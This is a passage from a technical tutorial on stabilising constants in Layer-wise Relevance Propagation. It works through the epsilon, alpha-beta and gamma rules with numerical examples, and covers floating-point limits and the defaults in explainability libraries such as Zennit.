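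Bach and colleagues observed this kind of effect in heatmaps for a network trained on ImageNet. The heatmaps had the finest detail and the most negative relevance at ε = 0.01, and were coarser and had less negative relevance at ε = 100.

The stabiliser scales positive and negative shares within any one neuron by the same factor, so the explanation has to involve differences between neurons. One suggested explanation is that neurons with small pre-activations produce much of the negative relevance. A small pre-activation often results from positive and negative contributions nearly cancelling, in which case the neuron passes down almost as much negative relevance as positive. The stabiliser suppresses these neurons most.

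When the score being explained is positive, neurons with large pre-activations probably pass down mostly positive relevance, and they lose little of it. The remaining heatmap is therefore more positive. Bach and colleagues present this as a qualitative argument, which they checked on a small number of images. The argument rests on assumptions about the network that they did not measure.

### Losses over many layers

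Each layer has its own stabiliser, so the factors multiply. If every pre-activation is ten times ε in absolute value, each layer without biases passes on 10/11 of the relevance that reaches it, or about 91 percent. After 16 layers, the fraction left is

(10/11)^16 ≈ 0.22

So about 22 percent of the output score reaches the input, although no single layer loses more than a tenth. This fraction depends strongly on the size of the pre-activations.

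| \|z_j\| / ε in every layer | Passed on by one layer | Left after 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 85% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 22% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.0015% |

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) describes most common LRP rules as approximately normalised, meaning that the fractions of a neuron's relevance assigned to its inputs add up to about 1. For the epsilon rule without biases, this sum is |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). A sum of 0.91 might count as approximately 1 in one layer, but multiplying such sums across the layers of a deep network gives a product far from 1.

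In this calculation all the neurons lose the same fraction, so every pixel's score shrinks by the same proportion and a heatmap scaled by its own largest value looks the same. The loss matters if someone reads the scores as portions of the prediction or compares totals between images. In a real network, the pre-activations vary within each layer, so the stabiliser also changes the relative scores of the pixels.

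### Epsilon as a filter

So far the calculations have taken the relevance R_j as given. As the comparison with Gradient×Input showed, LRP-0 in a ReLU network usually needs no protection from small denominators, apart from the 0/0 case. In such a network, the stabiliser acts as a filter.

The derivation follows the earlier one for LRP-0. Assume again that biases are in the denominator and that the relevance of each neuron j in some layer has the form R_j = a_j · c_j. An active ReLU neuron has a_j = z_j, so the quotient it passes down is

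R_j / (z_j + ε) = c_j · z_j / (z_j + ε)

Input i then receives

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · c_j · z_j / (z_j + ε)

with the sum running over the active neurons. This is again an activation times a coefficient, so the form carries over to every lower layer. The coefficients follow the chain rule of calculus with one change: the derivative of an active ReLU, which is 1, becomes z_j / (z_j + ε).

The new factor is 0.09 when a neuron's pre-activation is a tenth of ε, 0.5 when it equals ε, 0.91 at ten times ε, and 0.99 at a hundred times ε. The epsilon rule therefore computes a version of Gradient×Input in which weakly active neurons pass back less of the gradient. Bach and colleagues identify the same factor when explaining why their heatmaps differ.

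The filter can also be described in terms of paths. Gradient×Input sums one term for each path from an input to the output through active neurons. Each term is the input multiplied by the weights along the path. The epsilon rule multiplies this term by the factor of every neuron on the path, and the output neuron's factor scales all the terms equally. One weakly active neuron is enough to suppress a path, however active the others are.

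On this reading, the loss of relevance is intended. Suppose the neuron in the running example is in a ReLU network and has c_j = 1, so that its activation and relevance are both 0.01. LRP-0 gives its inputs scores of 3.00 and −2.99, which nearly cancel. With ε = 0.1, the scores shrink to 0.273 and −0.272, and the stabiliser absorbs 0.009 of relevance. If the inputs' contributions are mostly the distracting signal that Kindermans and colleagues describe, with a useful signal of only 0.01, the reduction in these scores is worth the lost relevance.

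The amount absorbed also has a limit in this setting. It is

|c_j| · z_j · ε / (z_j + ε)

which is always less than |c_j| · ε. A neuron can thus lose nearly all its relevance only when that relevance is small compared with |c_j| · ε. The losses of thousands of weakly active neurons may still add up to a noticeable part of the score.

The filter depends only on the pre-activation, which is an imperfect indicator of what should be removed. With ε = 0.1, every neuron with a pre-activation of 0.01 loses about 91 percent of its relevance.

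| Contributions | c_j | Relevance | Amplification factor under LRP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 and −2.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 599 |
| 0.006 and 0.004 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.006 and 0.004 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Contributions cancel only in the first neuron. The second is weakly active because its inputs are weak, and LRP-0 would have divided its relevance without difficulty. The third is equally weak, but the output depends strongly on it, and the filter removes 0.91 of relevance that the network used. But a neuron with contributions of 300 and −299 keeps 91 percent of its relevance, even though they nearly cancel.

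The filter reading also requires an activation function that is zero at zero. For a sigmoid, the factor that replaces the derivative is the activation divided by the stabilised pre-activation. With ε = 0.1, this factor is 4.6 at z = 0.01 and 0.42 at z = 2, so neurons near zero still have the greatest weight in the backward pass and are not filtered out. The stabiliser only limits the size of the factor, which would be 50.2 at z = 0.01 under LRP-0.

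In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues also apply the epsilon rule to Fisher vectors, an older way of representing an image, where the small divisor again does not cancel. Each component of a Fisher vector is a sum of positive and negative terms, one for each small region of the image. Before classification, a normalisation step takes the signed square root of each component. The relevance a component receives therefore shrinks much more slowly than the sum that LRP-0 divides by. For example, a component of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, so the quotient contains a factor of 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. Bach and colleagues also spread the classifier's bias equally over the components, which gives even a component of zero some relevance. Without a stabiliser, the scores of the regions could become arbitrarily large.

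The constant has two functions, and which one matters depends on the network. It prevents explosions where a neuron's relevance does not shrink along with its denominator, as happens with sigmoids or when biases are left out of the denominator. In an ordinary ReLU network with biases in the denominator, it mainly filters noise. *X-REFINE* gives both filtering noise and preventing numerical collapse when a neuron's total input is near zero as reasons for using the rule.

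### Very small and very large constants

As ε approaches zero, the epsilon rule approaches LRP-0 at every neuron whose pre-activation is not zero. In a ReLU network with biases in the denominator, the limit is Gradient×Input, without the 0/0 that LRP-0 can produce. But if a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its contributions cancel exactly, the shares have no finite limit. For example, contributions of 3.00 and −3.00 give shares of 3.00/ε and −3.00/ε, which grow in magnitude as ε shrinks.

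Bach and colleagues note that as ε grows, all the shares approach zero and the stabiliser absorbs all the relevance. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a second problem with the rule and as a reason to normalise positive and negative contributions separately.

The heatmap need not fade, though, if the software scales it by its largest value. When ε is much larger than every pre-activation, the denominator is about ε for neurons with z_j ≥ 0 and about −ε for the others, so the division no longer corrects for the size of z_j. In a ReLU network, each neuron's factor z_j / (z_j + ε) becomes approximately z_j / ε, so a path's contribution is proportional to the product of the activations along it.

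As ε grows far above the pre-activations, the heatmap's total goes to zero, but its pattern stabilises and strongly active neurons dominate it. When ε is far below the pre-activations, a neuron with an activation of 10 and one with an activation of 1 pass back nearly the same fraction of the gradient. When ε is far above them, the first passes back a fraction ten times as large as the second, and this difference compounds from layer to layer. Increasing ε therefore shifts the explanation from following the gradient to mostly following the strongest activations.

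### How the size of the weights affects the scores

The bound |z_ij| / ε grows with the weights, because the contribution z_ij is an activation times a weight. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study why this matters for heatmaps averaged over many altered copies of an image, such as those with added noise or different colours.

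Their argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent values within a known range. The number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows with the square of the range. For the gradient, their bound on the range contains the product of all the layers' weight norms, which measure the weights' overall size. Doubling the weights in each of 16 layers multiplies that product by 65,536.

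They report that the corresponding constants for the alpha-beta rule do not depend on the weight norms, unlike those for the gradient and the epsilon rule. Their value bounds cover the alpha-beta and gamma rules. Their general results on matrices assume that a neuron's fractions sum to 1, which is not the case under the epsilon rule. The experiments also leave out the epsilon rule, so its place in the comparison is based on theory.

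For a ReLU network, the filter formula suggests why the epsilon rule belongs with the gradient. The rule's coefficients come from the same multiplications by weights as the gradient's, with additional factors between 0 and 1. These factors can only tighten a bound based on the weight norms, and the bound still depends on the weights.

The running example shows the dependence for a single neuron with a relevance of 1. If we keep ε at 1 and multiply both weights by k, the contributions become 3.00k and −2.99k.

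| k | Denominator | Shares | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.97, −2.96 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 27.3, −27.2 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 150, −149.5 | 299.5 |

Under LRP-0 the shares would be 300 and −299 in every row, because k cancels from the ratio. The epsilon rule makes the shares smaller, but it also makes them depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the weights by 10 changes the shares in the same way as dividing ε by 10, so a value of ε that greatly reduces the shares in one layer may have almost no effect in a layer where the pre-activations are a hundred times larger.

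## Choosing the constant and applying it in software

Published values of ε range from 10⁻¹⁶ to 1 because the symbol is used for two different purposes. A value between about 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁶ guards against division by a pre-activation of exactly zero and leaves almost everything else as it was under LRP-0. A value between about 0.1 and 1 is a filter that deliberately removes relevance from weakly active neurons. The table shows how much relevance a neuron without a bias passes on.

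| ε | Passed on at z_j = 0.01 | Passed on at z_j = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 99.98% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 98% |
| 1 | 1% | 83% |

### Four published values

Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a constant of 10⁻¹⁶. They explained networks that take graphs as input, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. They had found the alpha-beta rule unstable for any nonzero β when the inputs or weights contain zeros. Such zeros are common in their setting because one-hot encoding represents a category as a single 1 among 0s, and L1 regularisation pushes many weights to zero during training. If all of a neuron's contributions are zero, a tiny constant is enough, because 0 divided by 10⁻¹⁶ is 0, and zero inputs should receive no relevance.

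The constant does not protect against cancellation. A neuron with contributions of 3.00 and −2.99 has a sum of 0.01, so it would still produce shares of 300 and −299. The rule that Baldassarre and Azizpour print avoids this problem by using only positive contributions, but their code probably uses signed ones. Under the printed rule, every input's relevance would have the same sign as the output, whereas their explanations of single predictions contain both signs.

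In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) used a stabiliser of 0.001 for an LSTM that predicts the sentiment of film reviews. This type of network reads a text word by word and controls its memory by multiplying signals by gates, which are values between 0 and 1. The researchers needed no stabiliser for a much smaller LSTM that adds or subtracts two numbers.

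One variant, LRP-prop, needed ε = 0.2 on the film reviews. It splits the relevance of a product between the gate and the signal in proportion to their values, so it divides by their sum. Without ε, a gate of 0.50 and a signal of −0.49 would receive 50 and −49 times the product's relevance. With ε = 0.2, these shares shrink to 2.4 and −2.3 times. Arras and colleagues tried seven values from 0.001 to 1 and chose the lowest that gave numerical stability.

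Stability did not make the explanation accurate. One test removed up to three words per sentence, most relevant first, and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and removal guided by occlusion scores 100, LRP-prop scored 15, while a variant that gives all the relevance to the signal scored 97 with an ε of 0.001.

Higgs and colleagues used a constant of 0.1 as a filter in the Lorenz-63 experiment. They call this value relatively large and say it smooths the result by damping neurons with small pre-activations. However, they print the rule without the sign term. They standardised their data to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so an output of −0.1 would be quite ordinary if the network forecasts in those units. The printed formula would then divide by zero at the output layer, but the signed rule would not.

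In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) set ε to 1 for a network that detects tumours in tissue images, a choice they credit to earlier results by Montavon and colleagues. They used the epsilon rule only in the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

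Even such a large constant has little effect there, because the stabiliser at a single output neuron scales the whole heatmap equally and so changes only comparisons between images. Without biases, an image patch with a score of 10 passes on relevance of 9.09 and one with a score of 0.5 passes on 0.17, so the ratio between them rises from 20 to about 55. Hägele and colleagues normalise their heatmaps over many patches, so patches with weak evidence look somewhat fainter than they would under LRP-0.

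### Scaling the constant to the layer

The effect of a fixed ε depends on the scale of the layer. One solution is to multiply ε by the typical size of the layer's pre-activations, measured by their root mean square:

s = √((1/n) · Σ_k z_k²)

Here n is the number of neurons in the layer. The denominator becomes z_j + ε · s if z_j ≥ 0 and z_j − ε · s otherwise.

A version of this rule appears in *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, where users and developers of Zennit, a Python library for LRP, discuss faulty explanations. The user who reported the fault took the rule from a tutorial and set ε to 0.25.

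Suppose the neuron in the running example belongs to a layer of four neurons without biases, with pre-activations of 0.01, 2, 4 and −4. The root mean square is 3.00, so ε · s is 0.75 and the neuron's denominator is 0.76. For a relevance of 1, its inputs receive 3.95 and −3.93. The table shows how the larger share changes if all the layer's weights grow.

| Weights multiplied by | Larger share, fixed ε = 0.75 | Larger share, scaled ε = 0.25 |
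|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| 10 | 35.3 | 3.95 |
| 100 | 171 | 3.95 |

The contributions, the pre-activation and the scaled constant all grow by the same factor, which cancels from the ratio. Scaling the constant therefore makes the ratio independent of that factor, as it is in LRP-0 but not with a fixed constant.

A scaled ε of 0.25 is still a strong filter. A neuron whose pre-activation equals the root mean square loses 20 percent of its relevance, and 16 such layers would leave less than 3 percent of the output score.

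The shares also depend on the rest of the layer. If the third pre-activation rises from 4 to 40, the constant rises from 0.75 to about 5.0. The larger share in the running example then falls from 3.95 to 0.60, even though the neuron in that example has not changed.

The tutorial version computes one root mean square over all the images in a batch, so the explanation of each image depends on the others. This has no effect in the reported example, which uses a single image. The code that a Zennit developer proposes in reply averages within each image.

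The tutorial version also adds ε · s whatever the sign of the pre-activation, so in the four-neuron layer a pre-activation of −0.75 would give a denominator of zero. If every pre-activation in the layer is zero, the scaled constant is zero too. The tutorial code therefore adds a second, fixed constant of 10⁻⁶, which the user's example switches off.

The developer noticed that VGG networks need a larger ε when the rule leaves out the biases. We would expect this from the comparison with Gradient×Input, because without the bias the divisor no longer cancels against the neuron's activation.

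### Adding or clipping

The epsilon rule changes every denominator, including those already large enough to divide by safely, while clipping changes only those smaller than ε in absolute value. Clipping keeps the sign of z_j and uses max(|z_j|, ε) as the size of the denominator. The table compares the two methods with ε = 0.1 and a relevance of 1, for the running example and for a neuron with contributions of 8 and −3.

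| z_j | Method | Denominator | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Adding | 0.11 | 27.3, −27.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | Clipping | 0.10 | 30.0, −29.9 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Adding | 5.1 | 1.57, −0.59 | 0.98 |
| 5 | Clipping | 5 | 1.60, −0.60 | 1.00 |

The methods hardly differ for the small pre-activation. For the large one, clipping gives exactly the LRP-0 shares, while adding loses 2 percent of the relevance. This loss builds up with depth, so after 16 layers with pre-activations of 5 and no biases, adding leaves 73 percent of the relevance, while clipping leaves all of it.

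Clipped shares are at most twice as large as those from adding, because |z_j| + ε is never more than twice the larger of its two terms. The difference is greatest when |z_j| equals ε, where adding passes on half the relevance and clipping passes on all of it. Under both methods, shares are at most |z_ij| / ε in magnitude and still change sign abruptly as z_j crosses zero.

Clipping works well when ε is only meant to prevent division by zero, because it changes only the denominators that are close to zero. The choice is less clear when ε is meant to filter out weak neurons. In a ReLU network with the bias in the denominator, adding ε multiplies the gradient through a neuron by z_j / (z_j + ε), so the reduction shrinks gradually as z_j grows. Clipping multiplies the gradient by z_j / ε when z_j is below the threshold ε and leaves it unchanged above. A user who wants to suppress only the weakest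 neurons might prefer clipping, but then has to justify the threshold.

### Floating-point limits

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small constant to a much larger number can leave it unchanged. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant decimal digits, and 16-bit numbers have about three. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, covers roughly the same range as the 32-bit format but has only two to three digits. The table gives the absolute pre-activation at and above which adding ε has no effect, assuming the usual rounding to the nearest number.

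| ε | 32-bit | 16-bit | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 0.0039 | 0.00049 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.031 | ε rounds to zero | 4.8 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.9 · 10⁻⁹ | ε rounds to zero | 2.8 · 10⁻¹⁴ |

It is harmless if adding the constant leaves a pre-activation of 32 unchanged, because 32 is already far from zero. The problem is serious if the constant itself rounds to zero. The smallest positive 16-bit floating-point number is about 6 · 10⁻⁸, so a constant of 10⁻⁹ becomes zero and 0/0 gives a NaN again.

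An ε large enough not to be lost in rounding prevents a zero denominator, but the shares can still be enormous. With contributions of 3.00 and −3.00 and a relevance of 1, an ε of 10⁻⁶ gives shares of ±3 million, 10⁻⁹ gives ±3 billion, and 10⁻¹⁶ gives ±3 · 10¹⁶. These are all valid 32-bit floating-point numbers, but they far outweigh any other relevance the input receives, and rounding can erase smaller shares.

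In 16-bit arithmetic, even 10⁻⁶ is too small in this case, because the quotient 1/10⁻⁶ exceeds the 16-bit limit of 65,504 and becomes infinity. For a relevance of 1, ε has to be at least about 1.5 · 10⁻⁵ to keep the quotient finite.

Low precision also changes the pre-activations. Near 3, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0156 apart. If a program stores the contributions of the running example in this format, −2.99 becomes −2.984, the denominator becomes 0.0156, and the shares are 192 and −191 instead of 300 and −299. A contribution of −2.993 would round to −3.00 and cancel the 3 exactly. It is therefore safer to run the backward pass in 32-bit arithmetic, including the sums that produce the denominators.

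### Defaults in software

Koenen and Wright list iNNvestigate, Captum and Zennit among the most popular packages for explaining neural networks. By default, Zennit adds a constant of 10⁻⁶ without scaling it. The constant takes the sign of the pre-activation, with zero treated as positive. Clipping and scaling by the root mean square are optional, and Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that users can also supply their own function.

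Zennit also uses different names for the two roles of the constant. The parameter is called "epsilon" in the epsilon rule and "stabilizer" in rules that need the constant only to prevent division by zero. One of these is the Norm rule, which Zennit's documentation describes as essentially the epsilon rule with a fixed constant.

tdhook, a Python library, adapts its LRP code from Zennit and from LXT, a library for explaining transformers. It also adds 10⁻⁶ with the sign of the pre-activation and counts zero as positive.

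For the programming language Julia, Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* and the ExplainabilityMethods package also give a default of 10⁻⁶. ExplainabilityMethods has two helper functions for division. One replaces only denominators of exactly zero with ε, so it would leave a denominator of 10⁻²⁰ untouched. The other clips the denominator, replacing any near-zero value with ε or −ε.

Towhee, a library with code for explaining transformers, adds a constant of 10⁻⁹ to the denominator whatever the sign of z_j. The function looks like clipping because it adds the larger of z_j and 10⁻⁹ to the smaller of the two, but this sum is always z_j + 10⁻⁹. It is zero when z_j is −10⁻⁹, so the function needs a separate test for a zero denominator.

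| Software | Default constant | Sign | Result for z_j = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zennit | 10⁻⁶ | Follows z_j | 10⁻⁶ |
| tdhook | 10⁻⁶ | Follows z_j | 10⁻⁶ |
| Towhee | 10⁻⁹ | Always positive | 10⁻⁹ |

These defaults only guard against division by zero, so a user who wants the filtering that Higgs and colleagues describe has to set a larger value. Two papers that both report "LRP-ε" may therefore have used methods that behave quite differently, and a reader can't tell unless the papers give the value of ε and the layers it applies to.

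### Checking relevance layer by layer

A heatmap shows only the result of the backward pass, not where a problem began. The developer in the Zennit discussion posted a short script that prints the sum and range (largest minus smallest) of the relevances at every layer. The script starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and leaves out the biases, so the sum should stay at 1 if the rules conserve relevance.

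The table applies this check to three small examples without biases. In each, a relevance of 1 starts at one neuron and passes through two layers, and every neuron has its own two inputs.

| Contributions at every neuron | ε | Sum after layers 1 and 2 | Range after layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.45, 0.41 |
| 3.00 and −2.99 | 0 | 1, 1 | 599, 179,700 |
| 3.00 and −2.99 | 0.1 | 0.09, 0.008 | 54, 1,485 |

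In the first example, the sum falls while the range stays small, which indicates that the stabiliser is absorbing relevance without cancellation. Biases can cause the same pattern if the rule keeps them in the denominator. Reducing ε by a factor of ten distinguishes the two causes. If ε is small compared with the pre-activations, the relevance lost to the stabiliser shrinks to roughly a tenth, while the relevance lost to the biases hardly changes.

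In the second example, the sum is perfect but the range grows by a factor of several hundred per layer, which indicates cancellation. The layer where the growth starts needs a larger ε or a different rule. In the third example, both the sum and the range are bad because the constant absorbs most of the relevance but is still too small to control the shares.

A sum that rises or changes sign is harder to interpret. The stabiliser may have absorbed more negative than positive relevance, or a bias may have added relevance. If the range is in the millions, rounding error is also likely. When a NaN appears, the layer to inspect is the first one in the backward pass that contains it.

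The range depends only on the two most extreme values, so a thousand neurons with relevances of 1 and −1 have the same range, 2, as a single such pair. The sum of the absolute relevances would show the difference. The user who reported the ResNet50 fault printed this sum for the final heatmap, but it is worth printing for every layer.

tdhook has a function that automates part of the check by raising an error when the sums before and after a layer differ. Its default tolerance is strict. For a total relevance of 1 it allows a difference of two millionths, so a single neuron with a pre-activation of 5 and an ε of 0.1 would fail by a wide margin. Shares of 300 and −299 would pass, because the function compares only the sums.

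## Treating positive and negative contributions separately

The epsilon rule limits the damage from cancellation by absorbing relevance. In the same paper, Bach and colleagues proposed a second stabiliser that "does not leak relevance". It sums the positive and negative contributions separately and divides each contribution by the sum for its own sign. Because each sum contains contributions of only one sign, they cannot cancel in the denominator.

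Let P_j be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, and N_j the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The bias counts towards whichever sum matches its sign, so z_j = P_j − N_j. The alpha-beta rule is

R_(i←j) = α · (z_ij / P_j) · R_j  if z_ij > 0

R_(i←j) = −β · (|z_ij| / N_j) · R_j  if z_ij < 0

with α − β = 1 and β at least 0. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, so the usual settings have a negative β in their notation. Their own illustration, α = β = 1/2, would give both inputs of the running example a share of 0.5. That rewards an input for lowering the pre-activation, the same fault they found in sharing by absolute size.

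In the running example, P_j is 3.00 and N_j is 2.99. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributions get a total share of 2 and the negative ones get −1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 changes these shares to 1 and 0, which gives the z-plus rule, where only the positive contributions receive relevance.

For a neuron with contributions of both signs and no bias, the absolute values of the shares add up to α + β times its relevance. This factor is 3 for the first setting and 1 for the second, compared with 599 under LRP-0. The shares also no longer depend on the sign of z_j. Changing the second contribution from −2.99 to −3.01 reversed the signs of both shares under LRP-0, but here both shares stay the same.

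This stability comes from ignoring the relative sizes of P_j and N_j. Contributions of 3.00 and −0.01 also give shares of 2 and −1, although the second input hardly affected the neuron. The z-plus rule has the opposite problem in the running example, where it assigns no relevance to the second input even though that input cancelled almost all of the first input's contribution.

Biases still absorb relevance. If the neuron in the running example has a bias of 1, P_j rises to 4.00. With α = 2, the first input then receives 1.5 instead of 2, and the bias absorbs the other 0.5.

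### When all the contributions have the same sign

Summing positive and negative contributions separately prevents them from cancelling, but one of the sums can be empty. A neuron with contributions of 3 and 1 and no bias has N_j = 0, so the negative part of the rule is 0/0. Software that adds a tiny constant to the denominator turns this into 0. The inputs then receive α · 3/4 and α · 1/4 of the relevance, which sum to α · R_j instead of R_j. With α = 2, the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received, and 16 such layers in a row would multiply the relevance by 65,536.

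In the opposite case, with contributions of −3 and −1, the positive part is empty. Setting it to zero leaves shares of −0.75 and −0.25 for a relevance of 1 and β = 1, so the sum is −β · R_j. Under the z-plus rule, where β is 0, all the relevance is lost. This does not happen in the hidden layers of a ReLU network without biases, because a neuron with only negative contributions is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. It can still happen at an output neuron with a negative score, or with activation functions that can output negative values.

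In the small network from the first section, neuron A has contributions of 3 and 1, so its sum of negative contributions is empty. The table compares the rules on that network, whose output was 6.

| Rule | R_1 | R_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| α = 2, β = 1, empty part set to zero | 24 | −6 | 18 |
| α = 2, β = 1, full weight to the other part | 15 | −9 | 6 |

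The last row shows a simple repair. When one sum is empty, the rule gives the other a weight of 1, which reduces the rule to LRP-0 for that neuron. This is safe because contributions of one sign cannot cancel. The repair restores conservation, but with β > 0 the shares still jump when the last negative contribution vanishes. For example, contributions of 3 and −0.01 give shares of 2 and −1, while 3 and 0 give 1 and 0. In LRP-0, the jump is at z_j = 0.

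If all the inputs contribute with the same sign, a bias of the opposite sign prevents the 0/0 but does not correct the total relevance the inputs receive. If the neuron with contributions of 3 and 1 has a bias of −0.5, the bias receives the entire negative part, −1, and the inputs still receive a total of 2.

Nyiri and Gibaru state that the alpha-beta rule guarantees conservation between layers if the two weights sum to 1 in Bach and colleagues' notation. This is true only if every neuron with relevance to distribute has both positive and negative inputs, and if biases are excluded.

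In a layer with hundreds of active inputs, an empty sum is very unlikely. If the signs were random, the probability that a neuron with k nonzero contributions had no negative ones would be 1/2^k, which is 1 in 16 for k = 4 and less than 1 in a thousand for k = 10. Zeros in the inputs or weights leave fewer contributions per neuron, which makes empty sums more likely. Baldassarre and Azizpour reported instability for one-hot inputs and sparse weights but did not explain it, and empty sums are a likely cause.

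In one of their tasks, a network predicts which people in a group catch a disease from their contacts. They encoded yes-or-no features as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 because this helps relevance reach the inputs. It removes the inputs' zero contributions, but a person described by only four features could still have four contributions of the same sign.

### LRP-0 as an alpha-beta rule with a variable beta

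For a neuron with a positive pre-activation, LRP-0 gives the positive contributions a total of P_j / (P_j − N_j) of the relevance and the negative ones −N_j / (P_j − N_j). The two weights differ by 1, as α and β do. LRP-0 is therefore an alpha-beta rule in which every neuron has its own β:

β_j = N_j / (P_j − N_j)

For contributions of 3 and 1, β_j is 0 and relevance is conserved. In the running example, β_j is 299. LRP-0 is weak because β_j has no upper limit. The alpha-beta rule keeps β constant, which is a weakness when a neuron has no negative contributions to apply it to.

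A cap on β_j addresses both. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used such a cap in their experiments for *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They read β / (1 + β) as the ratio of negative to positive relevance, set it equal to N_j / P_j, solve for β and limit the result to 3. Their printed solution has P_j + N_j in the denominator, probably because of a sign error, since that formula never exceeds 1 and the cap would never apply. Solving their equation gives the β_j above. With the cap, the running example has shares of 4 and −3, and any neuron with a β_j below 3 keeps its LRP-0 shares.

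### The gamma rule

The gamma rule, from the 2019 overview of LRP, reduces β_j more smoothly. It multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ, with γ > 0, and then takes the ratio as LRP-0 does:

R_(i←j) = (z_ij + γ · z_ij⁺) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ · z_kj⁺) · R_j

Here z_ij⁺ is z_ij if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The denominator is (1 + γ) · P_j − N_j. With γ = 0.25, the positive term in the running example rises from 3.00 to 3.75, the denominator becomes 0.76, and the shares are 4.93 and −3.93. The shares sum to 1, so without a bias, the rule conserves relevance exactly. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the factor 1 + γ cancels and the rule reduces to LRP-0.

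This is again an alpha-beta rule with a variable β, now equal to N_j / ((1 + γ) · P_j − N_j). The table gives β for two neurons without biases.

| Rule | Contributions 3.00 and −2.99 | Contributions 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 299 | 0 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | 3.93 | 0 |
| LRP-0 with β capped at 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2 | 1 | 1 (conservation fails) |
| Z-plus rule | 0 | 0 |

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) derives the gamma rule's amplification factor for an active ReLU neuron. With c = N_j / P_j, it is

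1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

In the running example c is 0.997, and the factor falls from 599 at γ = 0 to 8.87 at γ = 0.25 and 2.99 at γ = 1. Since c is below 1 for an active neuron, the factor stays below 1 + 2/γ however closely the contributions cancel, which gives a limit of 9 for γ = 0.25. Increasing γ shrinks both the positive and the negative shares, and the rule approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows without limit.

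### A division by zero created by gamma

The limit of 1 + 2/γ depends on z_j being positive. If z_j is negative, enlarging the positive contributions moves the denominator towards zero. It equals z_j + γ · P_j, which vanishes at

γ = |z_j| / P_j

A neuron with contributions of 3 and −4 has z_j = −1, which is far enough from zero for LRP-0 to distribute its relevance without difficulty. The gamma rule fails for the same neuron at γ = 1/3, because the 3 becomes 4 and cancels the −4, leaving a denominator of zero.

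| γ | Denominator | Shares for R_j = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3, 4 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −15, 16 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −39, 40 |
| 1/3 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 21, −20 |
| 1 | 2 | 3, −2 |

The shares grow on both sides of 1/3 and change sign there. This is harmless in a plain ReLU network, because such neurons receive no relevance. But skip connections can give these neurons relevance, so one participant in the Zennit discussion of faulty ResNet50 heatmaps suspected that this behaviour was the cause.

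The participant proposed enlarging the contributions that have the same sign as z_j, so that the denominator always moves away from zero. With γ = 0.25, the −4 becomes −5, the denominator is −2, and the shares are −1.5 and 2.5. The participant reported that, in a small trial, this version kept the total relevance at the input bounded and produced sensible heatmaps.

The repair brings back a limited jump at z_j = 0. For a fixed relevance of 1, the running example has shares of 4.93 and −3.93, and changing −2.99 to −3.01 turns them into −3.93 and 4.93. Under the plain gamma rule, the same change gives 5.07 and −4.07.

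*Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) gives a version of the repaired rule and uses it to explain a network with leaky ReLU activations, which scale negative values down instead of removing them. A layer's inputs can therefore be negative, and a negative contribution can come from a positive activation with a negative weight or a negative activation with a positive weight. For a neuron with z_j < 0, the rule enlarges both kinds. With γ = 0 the procedure amounts to Gradient×Input, and in a standard ReLU network it reduces to the original gamma rule. According to the paper, the robustness that a positive γ provides matters most in the first layers.

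*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) presents both versions of the gamma rule, noting that the simple one assumes positive inputs and activations and calling the other the generalised rule. Zennit listed the simple rule in version 0.4.7 and the generalised one in version 0.5.0. Results from different versions of Zennit may therefore differ for networks in which neurons with negative pre-activations carry relevance. Julia-XAI offers the generalised rule for leaky ReLU layers, with a default γ of 0.25.

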